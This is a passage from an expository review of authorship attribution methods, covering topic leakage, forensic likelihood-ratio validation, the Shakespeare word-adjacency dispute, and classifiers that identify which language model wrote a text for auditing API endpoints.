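| Support vector machine, rarer words masked | 97.2% | 90.1% | 94.8% |

Naive Bayes had learned something about the authors, because it scored 44.6% on the swapped test, where a classifier that followed only the fandom would score 0%. But the fandom outweighed the author in slightly more than half of the chunks, which could not be seen from the perfect score in the first column. Three-character sequences can still be useful for attribution, since the same method reached 91.7% in an unfamiliar fandom once each author's training texts covered two fandoms.

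In *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022) found the same weakness in neural networks that compare pairs of Reddit posts. They scored the networks by AUC, the probability that a random same-author pair gets a higher similarity score than a random different-author pair. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

One network was trained with different-author pairs drawn at random from 100 forums. It scored 0.79 on test pairs of the same kind, 0.63 when each different-author pair came from a single forum, and 0.58 when each came from a single conversation. The network could have achieved much of the 0.79 without using style at all. About 55% of the same-author pairs shared a forum, compared with 2% of the random different-author pairs, so labelling a pair "same author" whenever the forums matched would score about 0.77.

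In the same-conversation test, by contrast, shared subject matter is evidence against a common author, because every different-author pair shares a conversation but only about 27% of same-author pairs do. A network could do well by penalizing similar content, so Wegmann and colleagues tested a network trained on same-conversation pairs under all three conditions. It scored 0.71, 0.70 and 0.69, which suggests that it had learned cues that work whether or not the subject matches. These included missing final punctuation and the choice between straight and curly apostrophes, though an apostrophe's shape may depend on the writer's device rather than the writer's habits.

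### The topic confusion task

A classifier may score low on an unfamiliar topic because it relied on topic to identify authors, or because its features capture too little of the authors' styles. *The Topic Confusion Task* (Altakrori, Cheung and Fung, 2021) presents a test that separates these causes by examining which wrong author the classifier picks.

Suppose that Ann, Ben, Cleo and Dan all write about both politics and sport. The researcher puts Ann and Ben in one group and Cleo and Dan in the other, and divides their articles like this:

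| | Politics | Sport |
|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben | Training | Test |
| Cleo and Dan | Test | Training |

The classifier sees the authors' names during training but not the groups or the topic labels. Articles on other topics serve to tune its settings. It then receives one of Ann's articles on sport, and there are three kinds of answer:

- Ann is correct.
- Ben is a same-group error. The classifier learned both Ann and Ben from politics articles, so the topic gives it no reason to prefer Ben. It has failed to tell their styles apart.
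- Cleo or Dan is a cross-group error. The classifier learned both of them from articles about sport, so the topic may have misled it.

Some cross-group errors would occur even if topic had no influence, because the other group contains two wrong candidates and Ann's own group only one. Suppose the classifier gets 70 of 100 test articles right and makes 5 same-group errors and 25 cross-group errors. If errors in recognizing style were spread evenly across the three wrong candidates, we would expect about 10 cross-group errors for the 5 same-group errors. The other 15 cross-group errors are probably due to topic.

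Altakrori and colleagues ran the task on *Guardian* columns, with twelve authors in two groups of six and 100 arrangements of authors and topics. Each author had five rivals in the same group and six in the other, so errors spread evenly among the rivals would give 1.2 cross-group errors for every same-group error. The last column of the table below shows their published averages after correcting for this. All figures are percentages of test articles.

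| Features | Correct | Same-group error | Cross-group error | Cross-group error beyond an even spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 371 traditional style measures | 63.1 | 15.7 | 21.2 | 2.4 |
| Word sequences | 62.5 | 7.9 | 29.6 | 20.1 |
| Character sequences | 70.1 | 6.8 | 23.2 | 15.0 |
| Character sequences, rarer words masked | 79.5 | 6.8 | 13.8 | 5.6 |
| Part-of-speech sequences plus style measures | 79.6 | 8.4 | 12.1 | 2.0 |
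| A BERT language model for each author | 51.6 | 8.2 | 40.2 | 30.4 |

The traditional measures and the word sequences were right equally often, but the traditional measures mixed up authors whose styles they could not tell apart, while the word sequences mostly followed the topic. The traditional approach therefore needs better measures of style, and the word sequences need safeguards against the influence of topic.

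An ordinary cross-topic test reports only accuracy on an unseen topic, so it can hide differences in cross-group errors. Part-of-speech sequences (runs of grammatical categories, such as article, adjective, noun) scored 71.0% on that test, and one version of the BERT method scored 71.1%. In the topic confusion task, the BERT version made cross-group errors on 39.6% of articles, compared with 16.6% for the part-of-speech sequences.

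A drawback of this design is that it needs at least four authors who have all written on the same three or more topics. Researchers had used the *Guardian* corpus for years, but even it had to be corrected before it could be used this way. Altakrori and colleagues found that some articles contained web-page code, some were filed under the wrong topic, and some were by people who were not among the listed authors.

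### Topic leakage in benchmarks

Most published accuracy figures come from shared benchmarks in which the training and test texts are merely labelled as having different topics. Sawatphol, Udomcharoenchaikit and Nutanong (2024) argue in *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification* that topics with different labels can still overlap heavily, a problem they call topic leakage. For instance, two fandoms about teenage wizards would count as different topics, though much of the vocabulary a classifier learned from one could also appear in the other.

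Sawatphol and colleagues examined fan-fiction data from PAN, a long-running series of competitions in authorship analysis. According to Wang's survey, some pairs of training and test topics had similarity scores of up to 0.97 out of a maximum of 1. A model that used only content words reached an AUC of 0.96, and still reached 0.95 when the researchers rebuilt the test to control topic similarity.

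The score may have stayed as high as 0.95 because the rebuilt test still leaks topic, or because content words carry some personal style, since one writer says "terrific" where another says "great". Wang therefore treats a high score from content words as a reason to inspect a benchmark, not as proof that the benchmark measures topic. In the PAN data, two texts by the same author tend to be closer in topic than two texts by different authors, which is further evidence of a shortcut. Another team found that neural verifiers trained on this data relied on names, and that removing the names improved their performance on posts from a dark-web forum.

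Leakage also affects which method appears best, because the top method can change with the topics in the test set. Sawatphol and colleagues propose using fewer topics that differ more from one another, which they found made the ranking of methods more stable. The best PAN system reached an AUC of 0.99 on unseen authors and fandoms, but when Halvani and colleagues ran twelve verification methods on Reddit texts with mismatched topics, the best one scored 0.533, close to chance. PAN's organizers have cautioned that near-perfect scores on fan fiction may make verification look "almost solved".

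### Four remedies

Choosing topic-neutral features worked for the two Greek journalists, but nobody has found a class of features that is neutral everywhere. Wang describes a study that sorted three-character sequences into ten types. Sequences with a punctuation mark in the middle were the least useful type on a newswire collection, at 12.4% accuracy, and the most useful across topics in the *Guardian*, at 46.1%. Features that seem safe on one collection may therefore work poorly on another.

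Masking hides some of a text's words but keeps its structure. One common version replaces each letter of less frequent words with an asterisk and leaves common words and punctuation alone. In the topic confusion task, masking cut cross-group errors from 23.2% to 13.8% when attribution used character sequences, and left same-group errors at 6.8%, so it reduced the influence of topic without any visible loss of style. Wang reports another *Guardian* experiment in which masking raised accuracy from 66.2% to 75.1% across topics and from 39.4% to 58.9% across genres. On a collection where the topic did not change, masking lowered accuracy from 80.6% to 78.2%.

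The effect of masking depends heavily on which words are masked. Masking names raised one character-based model's score across topics from 70.4% to 80.3%. Masking common nouns instead left it at 69.1%, and lowered the score by 14.3 percentage points on a collection of film reviews, where word choice had been useful evidence. Neural networks that learn their own representation of an author have often performed worse with masking. In one search experiment, a mask based on parts of speech lowered the share of an author's texts found in the top eight results from 22.6% to 19.1%, whereas a mask that the network learned during training raised it to 24.7%. Wang notes that these studies changed the type of model and the type of mask together, so they do not show which of the two determines whether masking helps.

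A classifier can also be trained on samples about varied topics, without altering their words. If an author's samples cover five subjects, no one subject's vocabulary runs through all of them, so the classifier has to find something else they share. *Cross-Topic Authorship Attribution* (Sapkota, Solorio and colleagues, 2014) tested this on the 21 students' texts. With four training documents per author in every condition, training on several topics gave significantly better results than training on one in all 24 comparisons. In one comparison, accuracy rose from 18.8% to 26.4%. With all the documents from the other topics used for training, accuracy for chat reached 57.5%, well above the 39.2% from training on the test topic, though the larger amount of text accounts for some of that. The result agrees with the fan-fiction experiment, in which a second fandom in the training data made an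 unfamiliar one manageable. It is not independent of the earlier student experiment, since both used the same 21 people.

Comparing texts with the same topic and genre prevents differences in either from being mistaken for differences between authors. In a Dutch experiment from 2002, eight literature students each wrote nine texts on set topics in three genres, and the researchers compared only texts that matched in both. Using the rates of 60 function words, they identified the right one of two authors 81.5% of the time. That is well below the 96% for the Greek journalists, but it is easier to interpret because topic and genre could not have helped. Scholars can rarely arrange such a match for a disputed historical text, but an auditor can do so for two endpoints by sending them identical prompts. A matched test supports conclusions only about the conditions it matched, so two students who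 can be told apart by their essays might still be indistinguishable in chat.

Wang concludes from this literature that topic-independence is a property of a whole procedure, not of a feature alone. The procedure includes the feature, its encoding, the rule that turns it into a score, and the texts used for training and testing. The word "marijuana" was harmless in one split of the students' texts but badly hurt attribution in another. Encoding can matter as much as the choice of texts. In a later study, Eder divided each word's count by the combined count of that word and words with similar meanings, instead of by the length of the text. With the same word list, his score for attributing novels rose from 0.908 to 0.959. A plausible reason is that this measures how often a writer prefers "ship" to "vessel", which depends less on how much of the story is set at sea.

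### A personal style or a personal register

Even a perfect control for topic would not establish what a fingerprint measures. A *register* is the kind of language that suits a situation's purpose, audience and medium. The linguist Jack Grieve argued in 2023 that stylometry works because authors use slightly different registers even when they write for the same occasion. In his demonstration, as Wang summarizes it, Grieve compared two opinion columnists of similar background at one newspaper. One mostly told stories about past events and recurring people, while the other mostly explained things, using many heavily modified nouns. Analyses of function words and of grammar separated the two writers along much the same lines.

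On Grieve's account, the columnists' function-word rates result from the kind of column each chose to write. If the columnist who told stories wrote an explanatory column instead, many of that writer's rates might change.

On the rival view, each person has an idiolect, an individual version of the language that persists from one situation to another. In one study, six White House press secretaries remained recognizable over a year or two although they all had the same job and setting. In another, 18 people summarized the same text twice, thirty days apart, and each repeated at least one sequence of seven to nine characters that nobody else used. Both results show that individual habits last for a while, but neither study changed the register, so the results are also consistent with Grieve's account.

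Studies that follow the same people across registers provide better evidence, and their results are mixed. The 82% accuracy on an unseen genre suggests that some of a writer's style carries over, at least when the known samples are varied. But methods that worked well on nine authors within either classical or vernacular Chinese dropped to near-chance accuracy when trained on the classical texts and tested on the vernacular ones. In an early pilot study on English, the two largest patterns in common-word rates followed register, and differences between authors appeared only in the third. Crime novels by different people grouped together, while one writer's literary criticism stood apart from his crime fiction.

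These experiments suggest that personal habits survive a change of register but often affect the writing less than the change does. They do not refute Grieve, because a student who tells stories in an essay may also tell stories in a blog post, and would then carry a preferred register from one genre to the other. Wang suggests running one method through three kinds of test: the same authors in several genres, different authors in one conversation, and parallel texts with identical content. The results could decide between the two accounts only if supporters of each first said which differences belong to the person and which to the situation.

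## How forensic text comparison validates a method for a particular case

Forensic text comparison is the branch of authorship analysis that compares a questioned document with a known person's writing to produce evidence for a court. Validating a method means measuring how often it is wrong on texts whose authors are known. Accuracy depends on length, topic, genre and the other candidate authors, so an error rate measured on one collection may not hold for the document in a particular case.

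*The Idea of Progress in Forensic Authorship Analysis* (Grant, 2022) adopts the distinction between foundational and applied validity from a 2016 report by scientific advisers to the US president. A method has foundational validity if studies by several groups have measured its false-positive rate and its sensitivity (the share of true matches it finds) on general problems. It has applied validity if it also works under the specific conditions of a particular kind of case. US federal judges can consider a method's known error rate when deciding whether to admit expert evidence, so it matters which conditions the rate came from. Grant cites a case that relied on an automatic voice-comparison system nobody had tested under realistic conditions. A later study found that the system did much worse under such conditions, so the accuracy figures given to the court were too high.

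*Validation in Forensic Text Comparison* (Ishihara, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) sets out two requirements for avoiding this error. The test must reproduce the conditions of the case and use data relevant to it. If the disputed text is a handwritten letter, for example, social media posts are the wrong material for measuring the method's accuracy.

### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio, which Mosteller and Wallace used to weigh Madison against Hamilton, also suits evidence in court. In a criminal case, $H_p$ might be that the defendant wrote the questioned document and $H_d$ that someone else did. For evidence $E$,

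$$LR = \frac{p(E\mid H_p)}{p(E\mid H_d)}.$$

The numerator of the likelihood ratio reflects how similar the questioned text is to the defendant's writing, and the denominator reflects how typical their shared features are of other people's writing. A close match on habits that most people have therefore gives a ratio near 1, which is almost no evidence.

The ratio does not tell a jury how probable it is that the defendant wrote the document. That also depends on the prior odds, which are the odds before anyone considers the textual evidence:

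$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times LR.$$

Suppose that 21 people could have written an anonymous letter and no other evidence points to any one of them. The prior odds against a particular suspect are 20 to 1. A likelihood ratio of 100 turns them into posterior odds of 5 to 1 in favor, or a probability of about 83%. If 10,001 people could have written the letter, the same ratio leaves the odds at 100 to 1 against. The probability that a flagged endpoint is serving a substituted model also depends on the prior odds, and therefore on how common substitution is.

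Experts are supposed to report only the likelihood ratio, because weighing the other evidence is the job of the judge or jury. Grant cites experiments in which mock jurors changed their minds less than the ratio warranted and tended to treat weak evidence of guilt as evidence of innocence.

### From word counts to a calibrated ratio

Ishihara and colleagues counted the 140 most common tokens in each text, mainly function words and punctuation marks. Their statistical model, the Dirichlet-multinomial, assumes that each writer has a personal set of probabilities for these tokens, and that these sets vary across the population in a way that a list of parameters $A$ describes. If $X$ and $Y$ are the counts from two texts, the score is

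$$\frac{B(A)\,B(A+X+Y)}{B(A+X)\,B(A+Y)},$$

where $B$ is the multivariate beta function. This is the probability of the two sets of counts if one writer produced both, divided by their probability if two writers did.

A two-word example shows how the score takes account of typicality. Suppose that people on average write "while" ten times as often as "whilst", so that $A = (10, 1)$, and that each text contains two uses of one word or the other. If both texts use "whilst" twice, the score is 4.4. If both use "while" twice, the score is only 1.03, because most pairs of writers would do the same. If one text uses "while" twice and the other uses "whilst" twice, the score is 0.73.

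With 140 tokens, the raw score is often too extreme or off-center. One likely reason is that words cluster and provide partly overlapping evidence, as Mosteller and Wallace found in the *Federalist*. Calibration corrects the score using pairs of texts whose authorship is known. If a score of 1,000 turns up only eight times as often among same-author pairs as among different-author pairs, it is converted to a likelihood ratio of 8. Ishihara and colleagues used logistic regression for this conversion, which shifts and stretches the logarithms of the scores without changing the ranking of the pairs.

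They measured the quality of the resulting ratios with the log-likelihood-ratio cost, $C_{llr}$. For $N_s$ same-author pairs and $N_d$ different-author pairs,

$$C_{llr} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{i}\log_2\left(1+\frac{1}{LR_i}\right)+\frac{1}{N_d}\sum_{j}\log_2(1+LR_j)\right].$$

$C_{llr}$ penalizes confident errors most heavily. For a different-author pair, the penalty is 6.66 for a likelihood ratio of 100, 3.46 for a ratio of 10, and 0.14 for a ratio of 1/10, which correctly favors different authors. A system that reported a ratio of 1 for every pair would score exactly 1, so a system with a $C_{llr}$ above 1 performs worse than one that provides no evidence. $C_{llr}$ is the sum of discrimination loss, which would remain after ideal calibration, and calibration loss, which is the rest.

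### A test on product reviews

The experiment used 21,347 Amazon reviews by 3,227 people, each cut to about 700 to 800 words. The imagined case compared a questioned review of a beauty product with a known person's review of a film or television program. Ishihara and colleagues chose these categories because their texts differ greatly in content. They also prepared pairs from two combinations of categories that differ less, and pairs drawn at random from the whole collection. Each of the four sets had 1,776 same-author pairs and 1,776 different-author pairs. They used separate portions of the data to estimate the population's writing habits, fit the calibration, and test the result.

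The table gives mean costs. In the second column, the test, population and calibration data all came from the set named in the row. In the last two columns, only the population and calibration data came from that set, and the test pairs were always beauty and film reviews.

| Set of pairs | $C_{llr}$ when tested on the same set | $C_{llr}$ when tested on beauty and film | Calibration loss within the beauty and film result |
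|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty and film | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| Groceries and cell phones | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.19 |
| Home and electronics | 0.53 | 1.29 | 0.55 |
| Random topics | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.24 |

An expert who ignored the mismatch and validated the system on home and electronics reviews would report a cost of 0.53, when the true cost in this case is 0.78. Using those reviews to calibrate the ratios for the case itself would raise the cost to 1.29, which means the ratios would be more misleading than informative. Using random topics did not solve the problem either. Validating on the random set gave a cost of 0.64, and calibrating on it left the system barely better than useless for beauty and film reviews.

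Discrimination loss stayed at about 0.74 whichever data the researchers used for calibration, so the system still ranked the pairs about equally well. But its likelihood ratios no longer accurately reflected the strength of the evidence. A plausible explanation is that two home and electronics reviews by one person resemble each other more than that person's reviews of a lipstick and a film would. A system calibrated on the easier pairs would then mistake an ordinary effect of topic for evidence of a second author. The COAV method's threshold failed in a similar way on short chat logs.

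Even the matched result is modest, as one might expect when each side is a single short review. The experiment covers one collection and one model, and it did not control for the reviewers' devices or spelling checkers, or for people who shared an account. Topic is also only one of many possible mismatches, so applying the two requirements strictly would mean collecting new texts for almost every case. Ishihara and colleagues say that researchers have yet to work out which conditions an expert must reproduce and which can safely be ignored.

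### Validating a protocol

Grant proposes validating protocols, which are written procedures for particular kinds of question. One protocol might cover short messages with a few possible authors, and another emails of 50 to 250 words. Several analysts would apply each protocol to texts of known authorship, and the resulting error rates would describe the protocol, "not specific features, computer systems, or individuals' proficiencies". The analyst in an actual case would then check that the chosen features can distinguish between the people in that case. On this view, the PAN competitions do not validate a method for court, because they use neither forensic texts nor the conditions of real cases.

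A 2004 case shows what such a protocol would have to handle. London police had arrested Dhiren Barot on suspicion of terrorism and gave Grant's team forty hours to establish whether he had written a document of about thirty pages. This was a verification problem in which the possible alternative authors were not limited to a known list. The police charged Barot on the linguistic evidence alone, and he pleaded guilty before a trial could test it. Grant still thinks the attribution was right, but writes that the team used unvalidated features and had no protection against bias.

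Grant now recommends a protocol in which a case manager first checks whether the case is suitable, which means that the list of candidates is really closed, each text has a single author, and there is enough comparable writing. A second person, the analyst, knows as little as possible about the case and at first sees only the known writings. The analyst lists the features that separate the candidates, fixes that list, and tests it on known texts that the manager held back. The analyst sees the questioned document only after this test. This order prevents the analyst from choosing features because they support the expected answer.

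The suitability check can decide a case. When Russia challenged a $50 billion arbitration award to former owners of the oil company Yukos, Russia's experts concluded that an assistant, rather than the arbitrators, had written more than half of the sections. Grant and another linguist replied that the analysis wrongly assumed one author per section. In 2020 the Hague Court of Appeal agreed that this was a problem, since several people may work on the same passage of a judgment.

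### An audit of function-word networks

A dispute about Shakespeare shows how much a success rate can depend on the decision rule. The *New Oxford Shakespeare* credits Christopher Marlowe as co-author of the three *Henry VI* plays, partly because of a method based on word adjacency networks. Eisen, Segarra and colleagues (2016), in *Stylometric Analysis of Early Modern Period English Plays*, describe how it works. For each pair of function words, the program counts how often the second follows the first within ten words of the same speech, giving closer pairs more weight. It then converts the counts into probabilities $P(i,j)$ that word $j$ follows word $i$. The distance from a play $u$ to an author $c$ is the relative entropy

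$$H(P_u,P_c)=\sum_{i,j}\pi_i\,P_u(i,j)\log\frac{P_u(i,j)}{P_c(i,j)},$$

where $\pi_i$ is the long-run share of word $i$ in the play's network. The method attributes the play to the author with the lowest value.

To make the graphs easier to read, Eisen and colleagues took each play's distance to each author's profile and subtracted its distance to a profile of all the playwrights combined. A negative score therefore means that the play is closer to that author's profile than to the combined one. The subtraction does not change which author has the lowest score for a play, because the same number is subtracted for every author.

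Barber (2020), in *Function Word Adjacency Networks and Early Modern Plays*, argued that only a negative score should count as an attribution. If a play scored +0.4 for Ben Jonson, +0.9 for Shakespeare and more than +3 for everyone else, it would be attributed to Jonson under the lowest-score rule but to nobody under Barber's. The team had claimed 88 correct attributions out of 94 plays (93.6%) in its article on *Henry VI*, and 87 in the six-author study. When Barber applied the negative-score rule to the six-author results, 68 were correct (72.3%).

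Barber presented this as a rule the method requires, but the published formula only picks the lowest score. In *A Response to Rosalind Barber's Critique of the Word Adjacency Method* (2020), Segarra, Eisen and colleagues replied that they had never used the sign to attribute a play. They compared the zero point to that of a temperature scale, which can move without changing which of two days is warmer. They wrote that the method identifies which of the listed authors is most likely, not who wrote the play.

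The higher figure therefore measures attribution within a closed set, while the lower one is closer to verification because it requires the author to fit the play better than the average profile does. But zero is a poor threshold for verification, since Shakespeare wrote about 30% of the plays in that profile. Under Barber's rule, all of Shakespeare's and Marlowe's plays passed, but only 7 of Jonson's 16 did. Barber also ranked the 72.3% below Delta's success rates on the same plays, but this comparison is unfair because Delta could still pick the nearest author.

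Barber's argument is stronger on how the team interpreted close results. Shakespeare and Jonson had similar scores for the first act of *1 Henry VI*. The team considered Jonson implausible, so it took the near-tie as a sign that neither had written the act, and suggested Thomas Nashe, whom it had not profiled. When Shakespeare narrowly beat Thomas Middleton on one of Middleton's own plays, the team attributed the result to random error. A rule set in advance would have determined how to interpret a near-tie.

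Barber also repeated an objection by Pervez Rizvi that the team had used the same 94 plays to choose the most discriminating words and to measure accuracy. The team removed each play from its author's profile before testing it, but had already used the play to choose the words. Segarra and colleagues answered that the 100 most common words give about the same results. Barber proposed using 47 plays to choose the words and the other 47 to measure accuracy, which would address the objection directly.

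Barber's audit re-scored published results without rebuilding the networks or trying the method on new plays, so the 72.3% is not a failed replication. Rizvi (2023), in *An analysis of the Word Adjacency Network method*, did run replication tests and found about 89% to 94% accuracy on whole plays, in line with the original claims. But accuracy on single scenes by Marlowe or Shakespeare was only slightly better than chance, whereas Eisen and colleagues had reported 91.5% for scenes in two-author comparisons. The scene result matters more for *Henry VI*, where the question is who wrote which parts.

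Genre may also explain some of the similarity. Eisen and colleagues noticed that Marlowe's profile, a third of which comes from history plays, was unusually close to four of Shakespeare's history plays. They still thought Marlowe's closeness to the *Henry VI* plays, which are also histories, was too striking for genre to explain fully. A test that matched the case would use single scenes from history plays by both men. The dispute continues. Egan, a member of the team, reports in *Word Adjacency Networks (WANs) for authorship attribution* that the team has released code for the method and published a rebuttal of Rizvi's analysis, and that a further exchange of letters ran into January 2024.

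### A checklist for any fingerprint

These questions apply to a disputed play, an anonymous letter or a served model:

1. Do the conditions match? The test should reproduce the differences in topic, genre, length and date between the known and questioned texts. For an endpoint, that includes the prompts and the serving configuration.
2. Are the alternatives relevant? The comparison texts should come from sources that could really have produced the questioned text, including those most like the named one. If the list may be incomplete, the method needs a tested way to answer "none of these".
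3. Is there enough text? Accuracy should come from samples as long as the questioned one, and a whole-play success rate is no guide to a single scene.
4. Did the analyst fix the decision rule in advance? The features, the threshold and the treatment of near-ties should be in writing before anyone examines the questioned text.
5. What are the measured error rates? They should come from texts that played no part in choosing the features or setting the threshold, with false accusations and missed cases counted separately. It takes about 300 independent trials without a false accusation to support a claimed rate below 1% (at 95% confidence).

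## Identifying the source model from ordinary text

Language models differ enough in their everyday writing that a trained classifier can often identify which one wrote an answer. The method needs no special test questions, so a buyer could apply it to answers already in a company's logs. Several studies report accuracy above 95%, mostly in tests where the true source was one of a few known models and the classifier was trained on thousands of examples from each.

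### Five chat models and one set of prompts

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected 11,000 answers from each of five chat models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. All five answered the same prompts from UltraChat, a public collection of instructions and dialogues. The researchers trained a classifier on 10,000 answers per model, starting from a language model that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its wording and meaning. The classifier correctly identified the source of 97.1% of the remaining 1,000 answers per model, compared with 20% for random guessing.

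Because every model answered every prompt, a topic word such as "cheese" appears in answers from all five and doesn't help identify the source. The fan-fiction classifiers lacked this control for topic.

To find out what gave the models away, Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment on altered answers from the same five models.

| What the classifier saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full answers | 97.1% |
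| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| Words only, in random order | 88.9% |
| Weighted counts of words and word pairs, with a simple classifier | 85.5% |
| Formatting only, with "xxx" in place of the text | 73.1% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Paraphrases by another model | 91.4% |
| Translations into Chinese | 91.8% |
| One-paragraph summaries | 58.1% |
| The first token only | about 50% |

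Shuffling the words destroys the grammar but keeps every word's frequency, which means much of the evidence is in the vocabulary. Claude used the function words "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the other four models. GPT-4o tended to use "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude tended to use "according to" and "based on". Several of these expressions are used to open answers, which helps explain why a single token was enough to identify the source of about half the answers. A host could suppress such openings with one line in a system prompt.

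The results on paraphrases are harder to apply to an audit. Sun and colleagues trained the classifier on paraphrased answers from each model before testing it on other paraphrased answers. An auditor who did not know that a relay was paraphrasing its answers would have no such training set.

### Shorter and edited answers

*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and measured how much evidence remains after heavier editing. The eight candidate models were Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3 32B, Mistral Small 3.2, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1, so random guessing would score 12.5%. All eight answered the same 799 prompts, and no prompt appeared in both the training and test data.

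| Version of the answer | Grammar and vocabulary statistics | Word and character sequences | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.7% | 80.1% | 81.4% |
| Opening and closing words, formatting, capitals and punctuation removed | 49.6% | 67.8% | 67.0% |
| Fully paraphrased | 53.3% | 68.2% | 71.9% |
| Fully paraphrased, then stripped in the same way | 41.8% | 53.9% | 55.9% |

The 81.4% is lower than Sun and colleagues' 97.1%, probably because this test had more candidates, used a simpler classifier and trained it on about 640 answers per model instead of 10,000. The features closest to traditional stylometry, in the first column of figures, did worse than word and character sequences in every row.

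Answers also become harder to attribute as they get shorter. The classifier identified the source from 50 words of the paraphrased and stripped text 22% of the time when the words came from the beginning or middle of the answer, and 27% when they came from the end. Unedited short answers are much easier to attribute. Sun and colleagues still reached 93.0% accuracy when they asked four open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B) for answers of at most 100 words. Eder often needed thousands of words to attribute novels, but these classifiers had far more known texts to learn from.

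### New prompts and new genres

A classifier trained on one kind of request may fail on another, even if it did not learn to use topic as a cue. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the four open models using their answers to one collection of prompts, then tested it on answers to three others, including two collections of real users' conversations. Accuracy was high, ranging from 88.3% to 99.1%.

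Modarres and colleagues likewise held out one of four prompt collections at a time, which lowered average accuracy from 81.4% to 75.5%. The kind of task made a much larger difference. In one held-out collection, accuracy was 95.3% for arguments and advice and 87.8% for creative writing, but 39.4% for combining several sources and 35.9% for rewriting a given text. When a model rewrites a paragraph, the original largely determines the content and structure. A company that uses an API mainly to edit documents would therefore have only weak evidence in its logs of which model produced the text.

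The training and test text also have to be in the same language. The same classifier scored 39.0% when trained on English answers and tested on Chinese ones. That test left out the word and character sequences, which do not carry over between scripts.

When several models answer the same prompt, an analyst can remove what their answers have in common, which is rarely possible with human authors. Modarres and colleagues represented each answer as a list of numbers, averaged the lists for all eight models' answers to the same prompt, and subtracted that average from each list. The resulting numbers represent how an answer differs from the other models' answers, and using them raised accuracy from 66.0% to 83.8%. The method requires every candidate model's answer to the prompt, which an auditor can collect but someone who has only a text of unknown origin cannot.

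A change of genre can still make attribution much less reliable. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) compares model and human writing only within news, because genre can outweigh the effect of an individual author. In *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026), Ko, Lee and colleagues trained Sun and colleagues' method on news articles by seven small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. It scored 89.9% on other news articles and 41.1% on essays by the same models.

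Ko and colleagues' own method, ATLAS, scored 99.8% on the news and 95.7% on the essays. ATLAS adapts a copy of one open language model to each candidate's writing, then checks which copy best predicts the questioned text. If copy $k$ gives a token the probability $p_k$, the token's score for candidate $k$ is

$$r_k=\prod_{j\neq k}\min\left(\frac{p_k}{p_j},\,1\right).$$

Suppose the copies for GPT, Claude and Gemini give a token probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. GPT then scores 1, Claude 0.5 and Gemini 0.125. ATLAS averages these scores, along with those from three gentler versions of the same formula, over the whole text and picks the candidate with the highest average. Because every score lies between 0 and 1, one odd word cannot decide the result, as "according" could have done in Madison's Federalist No. 39.

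### Model families and new versions

Models of different sizes in one family often write alike. In *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints*, McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2024) compared the word and part-of-speech frequencies of 27 older models with those of human writers, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. For parts of speech, the LLaMA models with 13, 30 and 65 billion parameters had divergences of 0.056, 0.055 and 0.053 from human text. Meta's OPT models varied more, from 0.048 to 0.162. The LLaMA models' part-of-speech profiles also had similar shapes, which matters because two models can be equally far from human text and still differ from each other.

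Similar models from the same family are difficult to tell apart. Sun and colleagues' classifier scored 59.8% at distinguishing four sizes of Qwen2.5, where guessing would score 25%. Modarres and colleagues scored between 61.4% and 72.1% on pairs of Llama models, where guessing would score 50%. Sampling settings were even harder to detect. Answers that Llama 3.1 8B produced with different sampling methods could be told apart at most 60% of the time. Ordinary text therefore provides little evidence about the configuration claim.

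Pooling answers makes weak classifiers much more useful. The classifier identified Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B correctly in 66.4% of single answers. If it is equally accurate on both models and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 101 answers would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

Pooling removes only random errors, but a new version of a model can cause systematic ones. Ko and colleagues trained classifiers on texts of 90 to 220 words by GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mistral Small (January 2025) and Llama 3 70B. They tested whether the classifiers could identify the model family of texts by three later models from each developer, the most recent being GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash, a 2026 Mistral Small and Llama 4 Scout. The tests included two new domains, patent abstracts and forum questions, written under a different system prompt. Guessing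 among the five families would be right 20% of the time.

| Test texts | ATLAS | Sun and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar domains, same versions | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| New domains, same versions | 98.0% | 95.0% |
| Familiar domains, newer versions | 84.3% | 72.0% |
| New domains and newer versions | 74.3% | 65.3% |

The new domains reduced accuracy only slightly here, perhaps because the training texts covered four domains instead of only news. New model versions reduced it much more, and the errors were skewed toward Claude. When both the domain and the version were new, ATLAS attributed 52.5% of the Gemini texts and 24.2% of the GPT texts to Claude. An auditor who pooled hundreds of those Gemini answers would conclude with great confidence that Claude wrote them. If a developer updates a model without changing its name, an auditor using an old classifier could therefore accuse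 an honest host of serving another company's model.

### When the true source is not on the list

Sun and colleagues tested how a classifier with a closed list of models labels text from a model not on the list. They added Microsoft's Phi-4 to the original five models and left out one model at a time. When they left out Grok-2, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok-2's answers to GPT-4o, which could easily be mistaken for strong evidence that GPT-4o wrote them.

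McGovern and colleagues found a similar weakness in classifiers that only have to decide whether a person or a machine wrote a text. They trained each classifier on human texts and the output of one model. The share of machine texts it caught fell by only 1 percentage point when they tested it on a related model writing in a new domain. It fell by 62 points when they tested it on an unrelated model writing in the familiar domains, so the classifier caught at most 38% of that model's texts. A new domain can also make detection much worse. On a collection of ChatGPT answers, average F1 fell from 0.985 to 0.818 when the test domain was new.

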